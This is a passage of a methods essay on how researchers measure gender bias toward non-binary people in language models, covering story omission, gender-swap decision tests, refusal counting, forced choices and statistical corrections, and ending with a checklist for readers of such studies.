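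The threshold of one term is very low. An answer about healthcare or policy will almost always contain medical or legal words, and a single mention of a court ruling doesn't make an answer legalistic. Parsons gives no comparable figure for questions about cisgender people, so we can't tell from the 94% how much more often the models use this language for trans people. A stronger test would use the same questions for both groups, leave out questions about law and medicine, and measure how much of each answer is legal or medical.

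### Characters who never appear

In most of the studies so far, researchers asked for a non-binary character or a text about trans people. To measure omission, they have to leave gender out of the prompt and see which characters the model invents. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues did this in *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) with 500,000 short texts that five models wrote between August and November 2023. They asked the models for stories about Americans at school, at work or in relationships.

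In the prompts that gave neither character more power than the other, fewer than 0.5% of characters had non-binary pronouns in every model except ChatGPT 3.5, which reached 3.9% in the school stories. Shieh and colleagues compared such shares with the American population:

representation ratio = share of characters in the group / share of people in the group

A ratio of 1 means that the stories match the population. The median ratio was 1.07 for women and 0.10 for non-binary characters, who therefore appeared about a tenth as often as expected from population figures.

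Pronouns are an imperfect guide to whether a character is non-binary, because some non-binary people use *he* or *she*. But 84% of the respondents in Dev and colleagues' small survey used *they*, so this alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. A small sample would be much weaker evidence. None of the 40 neutral texts in Gaba and colleagues' study used *they* for the main character, but if 1% of a model's main characters were non-binary, a sample of 40 would include none about two-thirds of the time.

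Some methods can't detect non-binary characters. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write 75 stories for each of 106 occupations and used software to infer each character's gender from their name. It excluded characters whose names the software scored as almost exactly neutral and counted all others as men or women, so a non-binary character called Emma would have counted as a woman.

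A character without a stated gender isn't necessarily non-binary. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes earlier work by Gillespie in which models from Microsoft and OpenAI often gave the subject of an ambiguous story no gender. Gillespie suspected that developers had intervened to avoid controversy over pronouns.

Safety measures may contribute to omission in another way. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund analysed Swedish and English stories and found that models often treated dominant identities as the default, while safety measures could treat any discussion of identity as inappropriate. Dev and colleagues describe how omission could then continue, because writers who rely on language models may leave non-binary people out of their own work, and later models learn from that work.

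The last two associations in the *StereoTales* table suggest that newer models sometimes introduce non-binary characters without being asked to. But ten of the 23 models did so disproportionately often when the prompt described a progressive, and four did when it described someone in the arts. If developers raised the overall number of non-binary characters without changing this pattern, models would leave non-binary people out less often, but the stereotype would appear more often.

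## Testing decisions about men, women and non-binary people

A model that writes most non-binary characters as artists might still approve loans for non-binary people as readily as for men. To test a model's decisions, researchers give it a case, ask for a yes or no, and repeat the request with only the person's gender changed.

### The gender-swap test

Suppose a text describes an accountant with good references but little experience, then asks whether a firm should offer them a job. One version calls the applicant male, another female and a third non-binary. The researcher reads off the probability that the model's next word is "yes" and divides it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The result, *p*, is then converted to log-odds:

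log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

The non-binary applicant's score is the log-odds of "yes" in the non-binary version minus the log-odds of "yes" in the man's version. If "yes" is the outcome the applicant wants, the score is a valence difference.

To convert a difference back into a probability, the researcher needs a starting point. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Adding 1.0 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) = 0.73, and adding 0.21 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21)) = 0.55. The same additions change the probability less when the model is already close to certain:

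| Probability of "yes" for the man | After adding 0.21 | After adding 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Log-odds are useful because plain probabilities leave little room for a preference to show when a model says "yes" to nearly everyone. But an applicant's chances depend on the probability, so a study should report both.

### Seventy decisions by Claude 2

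*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set of decisions that most later studies use. The researchers, all at the AI company Anthropic, had a language model write 96 decision templates and removed 26 by hand, including those in which "yes" didn't clearly benefit the person. The remaining 70 cover decisions such as job offers, mortgages, organ transplants and parole. Combining them with nine ages (20 to 100), five races and three genders gave 9,450 prompts.

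The team tested Claude 2.0 and used a regression to separate the effects of age, race and gender. With a white 60-year-old man as the baseline, Claude was more likely to say "yes" to women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to say "yes" to older people. The paper charts the size of each gender's effect but doesn't print the figures, so it's hard to compare them exactly with later studies. The direction of the effects stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the questions in other styles, though emotional wording made the differences larger and formal bullet points made them smaller.

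The favourable difference for non-binary people also shrank when a name and pronouns replaced the explicit label. That result is hard to interpret. Human raters recognised the intended gender of only 39% of the non-binary names, such as "Ocean", and the model may not have recognised it either.

Tamkin and colleagues then tried to remove the differences by adding instructions to the prompt, and two worked especially well. In one, they warned the model that discrimination for or against any group would have legal consequences. In the other, they told it that the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk and that it should decide as if it hadn't seen them. Both reduced the average score to about 0.15, and the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. The correlation matters because a model could also close the gender gap by approving everyone, which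 would make its decisions useless.

The figure of 0.15 is an average over women, non-binary people, four racial groups and age, so it doesn't show how much of the non-binary difference remained. It is still large enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.54. Instructions worked less well in *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), which adapted the 70 decisions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. The best instruction narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by an average of 27%. The study left out the non-binary category. When the English texts stated the person's gender, both models favoured women over men, by 0.19 log-odds in GPT-3.5 and 0.11 in GPT-4o.

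*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several problems with the questions that affect the dataset's validity, and uses the scenarios only as a starting point. Some of the texts break off early. A language model filled in the templates and smoothed the grammar, so a flaw can occur in one gender's version but not another's.

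### Six decision models in October 2026

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) ran the 9,450 prompts on six decision models. These are language models built to choose between options, so that other software can act on the answer without a conversation. The table gives the average differences in log-odds. The last column is the second minus the first, and Havinga didn't test it.

| Model (maker) | Women minus men | Non-binary people minus men | Non-binary people minus women |
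|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (TypeSafe AI) | +0.050 | +0.046 | −0.004 |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | +0.080 | +0.210 | +0.130 |
| clef-flash (Cloudflare) | +0.097 | +0.145 | +0.048 |
| granite-switch (IBM) | +0.082 | +0.126 | +0.044 |
| Kev (Jared Palmer) | +0.058 | +0.060 | +0.002 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | +0.018 | +0.024 | +0.006 |

Every model except d1 favoured both women and non-binary people over men by a statistically significant margin. Only Perplexity's model clearly favoured non-binary people over women.

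The differences were small. The largest change in the average probability of "yes" was 2.2 percentage points for non-binary people and 1.5 for women, both in clef-flash. Age sometimes mattered more. In granite-switch, raising the person's age from 20 to 100 lowered the log-odds by about 0.32, more than twice the difference between non-binary people and men.

Software usually acts on whichever answer is more probable, so a shift in the probability of "yes" changes the decision only if it crosses 0.5. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a "no" into a "yes", but the larger rise from 0.80 to 0.85 doesn't change the answer. Depending on the model, replacing a man with a woman changed 34 to 110 of 3,150 final answers (about 1% to 3.5%). Most of these changes were from "no" to "yes", but Perplexity's went both ways and d1's were more often from "yes" to "no".

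Havinga reports these counts only for pairs of men and women. Readers can't work out from the log-odds how many final answers change for non-binary people, because that depends on how many cases are close to 0.5. But Havinga released the open models' answers, so another researcher could count the changes.

Some of the changes may also be noise. Jev gave a different final answer to 135 of the 9,450 prompts when Havinga sent them again unchanged. The changes were concentrated in uncertain cases. TypeSafe's example confidence threshold for a yes/no answer is a probability of 0.75, and only one changed pair in the study had both answers above it.

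These results describe models that output probabilities by design. A chat assistant may reason through a case before answering, and *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (2024) warns that the probabilities of an initial "yes" or "no" may not capture such a model's uncertainty. Havinga's results point in the same direction as Claude 2's, but the figures aren't estimates for current chat models.

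### Gender, or any change of wording?

Language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence.

They applied the same check to the 70 decisions, using two sizes of Llama 3.1. The non-binary person's log-odds were higher than a white 60-year-old man's by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.70 in the larger one. The second difference is more than three times Havinga's largest and would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.67. They then paraphrased the man's version, changing about as much text as the gender swap had. The swap to "non-binary" did not change the answers significantly more than the paraphrase did in either model.

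This seriously challenges the idea that the models respond to gender in particular, but the test compares only how far answers move, not in which direction. Suppose calling someone non-binary raises the log-odds by 0.2 in all 70 decisions, while a paraphrase raises them by 0.3 in 35 decisions and lowers them by 0.3 in the other 35. The paraphrase moves the answers further, but its average effect is zero, whereas the gender swap helps the non-binary person every time. Yang and colleagues' test would show nothing unusual, while Havinga's, which averages differences with their signs, would show a consistent preference.

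Both results can therefore be correct. Havinga also averaged over 45 combinations of age and race for each decision, which reduces noise, while Yang and colleagues used one. But Havinga had no paraphrase for comparison and asked the final question in only one wording. A stronger study would measure the direction of both the gender effect and the paraphrase effect in the same model.

### Hiring and salary advice

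Few hiring studies include non-binary applicants. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) includes them by adding "(he/him)", "(she/her)" or "(they/them)" after gender-neutral names on 120 real CVs. The paper is based on a 2024 thesis, and the seven models it tests, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, are now old.

The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical CVs. They did not consistently prefer applicants with *they/them* pronouns over men when hiring, although they generally rated these applicants' qualifications highest. Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 offered these applicants lower pay than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the middle-sized Llama 2 offered them higher pay. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood the pronouns on the CVs, which would help explain the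 mixed results.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* reports on four versions of ChatGPT, released between June 2023 and May 2024. The researchers asked each version what opening salary a job candidate should request, usually with a sentence stating the candidate's pronouns. The table shows how much more or less, on average, each version told a *they/them* candidate to request.

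| Version | Compared with *he/him* | Compared with *she/her* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | −$1,124 | −$276 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | +$818 | +$1,601 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | +$1,161 | +$2,484 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | −$114 (not significant) | +$695 |

Candidates with *they/them* pronouns did better than women in three of the four versions of ChatGPT, but had no consistent advantage over men. Differences between pronouns averaged about 1% of the salary, far less than the differences between versions. The study also asked the question from the employer's side, in sentences such as "They have a bachelor's degree", but *they* is ambiguous there, so those results are weak evidence about non-binary people.

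Together, the two studies support a favourable difference less strongly than the 70 decisions do, because they state pronouns instead of a gender and cover older models.

### Why might models favour non-binary people?

Tamkin and colleagues offer two speculative explanations. The people who rated answers during Claude's training may have had different views from the typical American voter. Alternatively, training meant to counteract racism and sexism may have generalised too far, making the model more favourable to certain groups in general. For women, Gerszberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a model overcompensates when a question seems to risk a biased answer. Neither team tested these ideas.

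*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for the role of training. The study gave 13 models pairs of matching applications with male and female names and asked which applicants should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. This is what one would expect if developers had changed their training to avoid discrimination against women. But the study included only one model from 2023, and the later models differ from it in many other ways. The study also had no non-binary applicants.

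Havinga compared several decision models with the models they were built from, which comes closer to a test. One question was whether violence against a man is more acceptable than the same violence against a woman if it prevents a catastrophe. The original models already rated violence against men as more acceptable, so training them to make decisions didn't create that preference. But Havinga didn't give the original models the 70 decisions, and the victims in these questions were only men and women. (Havinga's separate experiment on guessing a writer's gender belongs with forced choices, in the next section.)

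The rarity of the label could also contribute, and none of these studies included a "cisgender man" to check this. Researchers have tested only one of these explanations, sensitivity to wording, on decisions about non-binary people, and they couldn't rule it out for Llama.

A researcher could test the training explanation fairly easily with an open model by running the 9,450 prompts on the base model, then again after instruction tuning and after preference training. If the favourable difference appeared only at the last stage, the explanation would have much better support. Whether the difference counts as a bias depends on the standards discussed earlier, whatever its cause.

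### When portrayals and decisions disagree

A request for a story specifies almost nothing about the character, so the gender label can influence the character's job, the plot and the tone. A loan application gives the person's income and credit history, so the label can influence less. Decisions about loans and jobs may also resemble cases where developers train models not to discriminate. A model could therefore repeat a stereotype about a group in its stories and still favour that group in loan or job decisions. This explanation is plausible, but these studies don't test it for non-binary people.

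*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested whether association scores predict bias in practical tasks. It compared scores from the Word Embedding Association Test, which Dev and colleagues used on non-binary words, with unequal performance in finished systems. The two were positively correlated only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

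Part of the problem was that the two kinds of test often used different words. When *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching words, the association test predicted bias moderately to strongly in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but hardly at all in detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the results also depended on the data. An association measure correlated with bias in a practical task when both used the same biographies, but on a different dataset it explained only 2.5% of the variation.

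The choice of association measure also matters. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), some measures correlated strongly with bias in classifying people's occupations, and others less strongly. Havinga also cites *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), which covers 19 models, as evidence that the link is unreliable.

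These studies used word embeddings and older language models, so they don't show how weak the link is in a current chat model. But Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word pairings predicted closely related decisions. An association score can therefore help predict a decision that involves the same words and stereotype, but it can't replace testing the decision.

Results can differ even between two practical tests. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models that favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' study. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked the same model for negotiation advice, and the salary targets it recommended were $1,594 lower for women than for equally qualified men. The other three models in their study also recommended lower salaries for women, with a gap of $15,915 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study didn't include non-binary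 people, but its results show that a model that favours a group in yes/no decisions may not favour it on pay.

People can be inconsistent in a similar way. In a small preliminary experiment by Dörr and colleagues, participants replying to applicants misgendered 15% of those who had asked for gender-neutral address, compared with 5% of those who had asked for feminine address and 3% for masculine. Yet the rates at which participants hired the three groups did not differ significantly.

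A "yes" decision can also reflect a stereotype. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports that ten models recommended mental health assessments more often for some transgender patients with digestive complaints. For Black transgender women, the odds were 1.5 times those of the control group (about 0.41 higher in log-odds). An assessment might help a patient, but it might also distract a doctor from a physical illness.

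One of the 70 decisions in Tamkin and colleagues' test is whether to continue someone's counselling. Hafner and colleagues found that all 16 models they studied associated non-binary people with mental illness. That association might lead a model to answer "yes" more often for non-binary people, and the test would count this as a difference in their favour.

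## Handling refusals, forced choices and statistics

After a model answers, researchers must decide which answers to count, how to count them, and whether a difference between groups could be due to chance. These decisions can change the size of a valence difference and even reverse its sign.

### What to do with refusals

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model 100 times to describe a man and 100 times to describe a non-binary person. The model describes the man every time, with an average sentiment of 0.22 on a scale from −1 to +1. It describes the non-binary person 85 times, with an average of 0.24, and refuses 15 times. Which group the model describes more positively depends on how the researcher counts the refusals.

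| How the researcher treats the 15 refusals | Non-binary average | Difference from men |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.240 | +0.020 |
| Counts each as 0 | 0.204 | −0.016 |
| Counts each as −1 | 0.054 | −0.166 |
| Counts each as +1 | 0.354 | +0.134 |

The average in the second row is (85 × 0.24 + 15 × 0) / 100 = 0.204.

A researcher can defensibly leave out the refusals if they claim only that the descriptions the model wrote were slightly more positive for the non-binary person. Those descriptions don't show what the model would have written in the 15 cases it refused. The model might refuse to describe the non-binary person mainly when a prompt invites criticism, such as "What annoys people about this neighbour?" The men's average would then include answers to harsh questions that the non-binary average lacks. Comparing only the prompts the model answered for both people removes this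 mismatch, but the result then applies only to those prompts.

Counting refusals as zero is defensible if the question is how much praise or criticism users receive on average, because a refusal contains neither. But those zeros can raise or lower an average, depending on the other scores. If the averages had been −0.22 for the man and −0.24 for the non-binary person, counting refusals as zero would have turned the non-binary person's disadvantage of 0.020 into an advantage of 0.016.

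The last two rows of the table show the most extreme results the refusals could hide. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgements, used a similar check because 7% of the answers weren't a clear yes or no. Depending on how the researcher filled in those answers, the effect size ranged from −0.025 to −0.32, so the effect was always negative but its size was very uncertain. In the invented case, the direction of the effect is uncertain too.

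There is only poor evidence that refusals conceal insults. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it wrote harmful text when a prompt called for it. This compares whole models rather than individual prompts, so a particular refusal could still conceal an insult.

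A better scorer can't solve the problem either. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. The researchers ran the refusals through seven scoring tools, and none identified this gap. One word list rated nearly all the refusals as unbiased, so including them made the model look fairer. Another seemed to detect the gap, but only because it contained the word "can", which matched every "I can't".

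A tool that analyzes one answer at a time can't detect that a model refuses one group more often than another, so Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to its scores. The gap in refusal rates they found may partly reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea, but their advice applies equally to gender.

### Refusal rates by gender

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested 800 requests for harmful text about each of five gender groups on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini and Llama complied most often when the target was men or women, less often when it was non-binary people, and least often when it was transgender men or women. Refusing is the right response to such requests, so these two models protected men and women least. The study doesn't show whether they also refuse harmless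 requests about non-binary people more often than those about men and women.

Harmless tasks can also produce refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues asked 16 open models to adopt a persona and do simple tasks, such as rating how polite a text was. Qwen1.5-32B refused 16.33% of the time when playing a non-binary person, but the later Qwen2.5-32B never refused with any persona. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the version of the model tested. The study also tested models that were playing a persona, not describing a person.

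Refusals are easy to miss. A search for "I can't" in the replies to Kashif and colleagues' second set of prompts missed 20 refusals because Llama had used a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, the refusal rate for North Koreans would have been 1.15 times the rate for Americans, instead of 1.76 times. Models can also avoid a task without openly refusing. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), only 38 of the 1,743 replies that failed to do the task were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Researchers should count evasions too, and separately record answers that come with a disclaimer or objection.

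### One person at a time, or a choice between two?

A researcher can ask a model "Should the non-binary patient get the kidney?" and ask the same about a man in a separate conversation. Or they can put both patients in one prompt and ask which should get it. The model can say yes to both separate questions, but the side-by-side question forces it to choose one patient.

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (June 2026), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues tested how much this matters. They adapted nine benchmarks so that each question had both forms, and focused on five of them. Their main analysis covered ten open models, which reasoned step by step and answered each prompt 25 times. For the side-by-side questions, they also swapped the order of the options, because models may favour the first one.

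The gender questions covered only men and women, so the study gives no result for non-binary people. It measured preference with a "parity gap", which is 0 for no preference and 1 or −1 for a complete preference. The table gives the smallest and largest gaps among the ten models, ignoring direction.

| Benchmark | Side-by-side question | Gap, separate | Gap, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Which sentence is odder, the stereotypical one or its opposite? | 0.23–0.45 | 0.51–0.65 |
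| RedditBias | The same, with sentences from Reddit | 0.02–0.16 | 0.51–0.82 |
| BBQ | Which person fits a stereotyped role, when the text gives no evidence? | 0.00–0.04 | 0.06–0.34 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should get a benefit, such as a kidney? | 0.01–0.05 | 0.03–0.77 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who probably wrote this toxic text? | 0.14–1.00 | 0.45–0.99 |

When the models had to choose, they favoured women for benefits and usually attributed toxic text to men. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest gap for benefits. It chose the woman about 89% of the time, but its gap was only 0.01 when it considered each person separately. Without step-by-step reasoning, its forced-choice gap fell from 0.77 to 0.24. In further tests where the text contained enough information to answer correctly, the two forms of question gave similar results.

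Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that separate questions give an "illusion of fairness" and that direct comparison exposes hidden bias. The results support using both forms, but the arithmetic explains part of the contrast. If *w* and *m* are the shares of "yes" answers for the woman and the man, the gap for separate questions is

(w − m) / (w + m)

Suppose a model answers yes for the woman every time and for the man 90% of the time. The gap is 0.1 / 1.9, or about 0.05, which looks negligible even though the man loses one chance in ten. If the same slight preference led the model to choose the woman in every side-by-side question, the gap would be 1, so the two numbers shouldn't be compared as if they were on the same scale.

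Adding a neutral option can also change the measured gap. When the researchers added "Prefer not to answer", Llama 3.1 70B chose it for 92% of the side-by-side questions about benefits, and its gap fell from 0.77 to 0.33. On this benchmark, the option changed the gap by more than five percentage points in six of the ten models, although the paper calls its effect marginal. Some of the change may come from the scoring. If a model gave only neutral answers to a prompt, the researchers recorded an even split between the genders, which is much like counting refusals as zero.

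Whether to ask about people separately or side by side depends on how the model will be used. A landlord who assesses applications one by one needs separate questions, while one who chooses between two finalists needs a comparison. A side-by-side study of non-binary people would have to cover three pairs (non-binary person and man, non-binary person and woman, woman and man), each in both orders.

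### A forced guess about a child's gender

Havinga asked the six decision models from the previous section whether the writer of a phrase was female, male or non-binary. The phrases were written to look like a child's. Eight of them, such as "Today we lerned about volcanos in class", contained no clue to the writer's gender. Each model saw every phrase 18 times, with different wordings and orders of the options.

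Jev chose "non-binary" 47% of the time, "girl" 40% and "boy" 14%. Two other models, clef-flash and granite-switch, chose "girl" more than 80% of the time. When Havinga added the option "can't tell", Jev, clef-flash, Kev and d1 chose it for every phrase that gave no clue to gender. Perplexity's model chose it 92% of the time and granite-switch 79%.

When Jev answered "non-binary" to the forced question, it was more likely choosing the nearest thing to "unknown" than greatly over-representing non-binary children, which a researcher who used only that question might report. Havinga didn't test the first explanation directly, but the 47% share of "non-binary" answers varied with the question's wording and the version of Jev, which suggests that it doesn't reflect a fixed belief about who writes such phrases. The share was 60% when the question asked Jev to imagine a writer and 33% when it asked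 who most likely wrote the phrase. In the previous version of Jev, the overall share was 66%.

A "can't tell" option can prevent meaningless guesses, but it can also hide a stereotype, because a model may choose it even when there is evidence. Jev chose it for 65% of the prompts with stereotypically feminine phrases, such as one about loving ballet. That may be sensible caution, since boys also do ballet. Asking the question both with and without the option shows how much of a result comes from forcing a choice.

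### Top answers and probabilities

Forced choices also exaggerate small preferences when researchers count only the top answer, the option with the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "girl" a probability of 0.55 and "boy" 0.45 for each of ten phrases. The average probability shows a slight preference for "girl", but "girl" is the top answer all ten times.

This happened with clef-flash. For the phrases without a clue, its average probability of "girl" rather than "boy" was 0.59, but "girl" made up 89% of the top answers that named one of the two. Counting top answers exaggerates a preference only when it is consistent across phrases. If the model had leaned towards "girl" for half the phrases and "boy" for the other half, the top answers would have balanced out too.

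Dropping uncertain answers can similarly distort the result. When granite-switch named a person in response to BBQ gender questions that gave no evidence for an answer, that person fitted the stereotype 76% of the time. Among the answers that passed a confidence threshold, the share was 85%.

Probabilities better measure how strongly a model favors one answer, while top answers show how software that relies on them would behave. Reporting only top answers can make a slight preference look like a strong prejudice, so studies should report both when the model provides probabilities.

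### Three differences and many tests

Comparing three genders produces three valence differences: non-binary people minus men, non-binary people minus women, and women minus men. The third helps readers interpret the other two, because a gap of 0.05 between non-binary people and men means something different if women and men also differ by 0.05.

For each difference, researchers usually calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if gender had no effect. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05. With three independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The three differences share data, so they aren't independent, but the risk is still well above 5%.

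Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The researcher puts the p-values in order and multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the largest by one. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. With invented p-values, the calculation is:

| Difference | p-value | Multiplied by | Product | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary − men | 0.010 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
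| Non-binary − women | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Women − men | 0.040 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.060 |

All three differences looked significant before the correction, but only the first still does.

Correcting for multiple tests left one of Havinga's results no longer significant at the 0.05 level. In the authorship experiment, Jev seemed to attribute stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more readily than feminine phrases to boys, but correcting for 16 related tests raised the p-value from 0.005 to 0.075. Jev's preference for non-binary people over men in the yes/no decisions remained significant after correction for 12 tests, which raised the p-value from 0.002 to 0.006.

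The number of false positives grows quickly with more traits and models. Hafner and colleagues' study covered 110 illnesses and 16 models, or 1,760 comparisons for each gender term. If gender had no effect, about 88 of these comparisons would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

### Counting templates, not answers

A p-value is also misleading if the researcher treats related answers as independent evidence. Havinga's yes/no test compares a non-binary person with a man in 3,150 pairs of prompts, but these are 45 versions of each of 70 decisions. If one decision favours non-binary people because of its wording, most of its versions probably will too. Asking a model the same question 100 times has the same limitation, because it gives a precise answer about only that question.

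Havinga therefore averaged the 45 differences within each decision and tested the 70 averages. If gender had no effect, each average would be as likely to be positive as negative. A computer can flip the signs at random 20,000 times, and the p-value is the proportion of those times that the overall average is at least as far from zero as the real one. A mixed-effects model, which Shrestha and colleagues used in their study of association scores, also accounts for related sentences, and it gave nearly identical estimates on Havinga's data.

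A correct analysis can't make up for templates that are too few or unrepresentative. Havinga warns that intervals based on only eight phrases are too narrow, and the phrases may not be typical of children's writing.

### Small differences and null results

Statistical significance doesn't show that a difference is large. *Hearsay* (2026) examined how often chat models refused to diagnose patients from medical images that weren't attached, using 13 descriptions of the patient. The refusal rate varied significantly with the description in six of nine tests. But in those six, the strength of the relationship, measured by Cramér's V, ranged from modest (0.20) to nearly complete (0.92).

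The invented case of the 15 refusals shows the opposite problem. If the scores have a standard deviation (typical spread) of 0.40 and the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference without the refusals is

0.40 × √(1/100 + 1/85) = 0.059

The 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.10 to +0.14. Neither +0.020 nor −0.016 is distinguishable from zero. With 100 times as many answers and the same averages, both would be statistically significant but in opposite directions, so the conclusion would still depend on how refusals are counted.

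A non-significant result does not establish equality, though it is often read that way. Khorramrouz and Levy found no significant gender differences in GPT-4o's responses (p = 0.087) and describe this as the one case without refusal bias. That p-value means only that the evidence fell short of the usual threshold.

To show that two groups are practically equal, a researcher must first choose the smallest difference that would matter, ideally before seeing the data. An equivalence test then checks whether the true difference is likely to be smaller than that in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between the negative and positive values of the chosen difference.

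Suppose the researcher decides that any difference between −0.05 and +0.05 is too small to matter. With the refusals left out, the 90% interval in the invented case runs from −0.08 to +0.12, so the test is inconclusive. With 100 times as many answers, it would run from +0.01 to +0.03. The model would then describe the non-binary person more positively, and the difference would be statistically significant but too small to matter.

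A null result also needs evidence that the test could have found a difference. The model has to treat the label as a word for a person, and the scorer has to distinguish descriptions people consider kind from ones they consider insulting. The researcher should also look at the results for individual templates, because large differences in opposite directions can average to zero.

### A checklist for reading a study

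- Did the researchers give a separate figure for non-binary people, and say which words they used for them?
- Did they compare non-binary people with men and with women separately, and include an equally specialised label such as "cisgender man"?
- Which versions of which models did they test, and when?
- Did they check that each model could use the labels and pronouns?
- Did they measure mention, tone, fixed traits or treatment, and do their conclusions stay within what they measured?
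- If they used trait words, did they include negative as well as positive ones?
- If a program scored the texts, did they check whether it gives identical descriptions different scores when only the gender label changes?
- How many refusals, evasions and disclaimers did each group receive, and does the result change if the researchers count them differently?
- Did the model judge one person at a time or choose between people? If it had to choose, did the researchers vary the order and try a "can't tell" option?
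- Do the figures come from probabilities or only from top answers?
- How many different templates did they use, and did they treat answers to the same template as related?
- How many tests did they run, and did they correct for that number?
- Did they report the direction and size of each difference, with a confidence interval?
- If they claim that there is no difference, how large a difference could they have missed?
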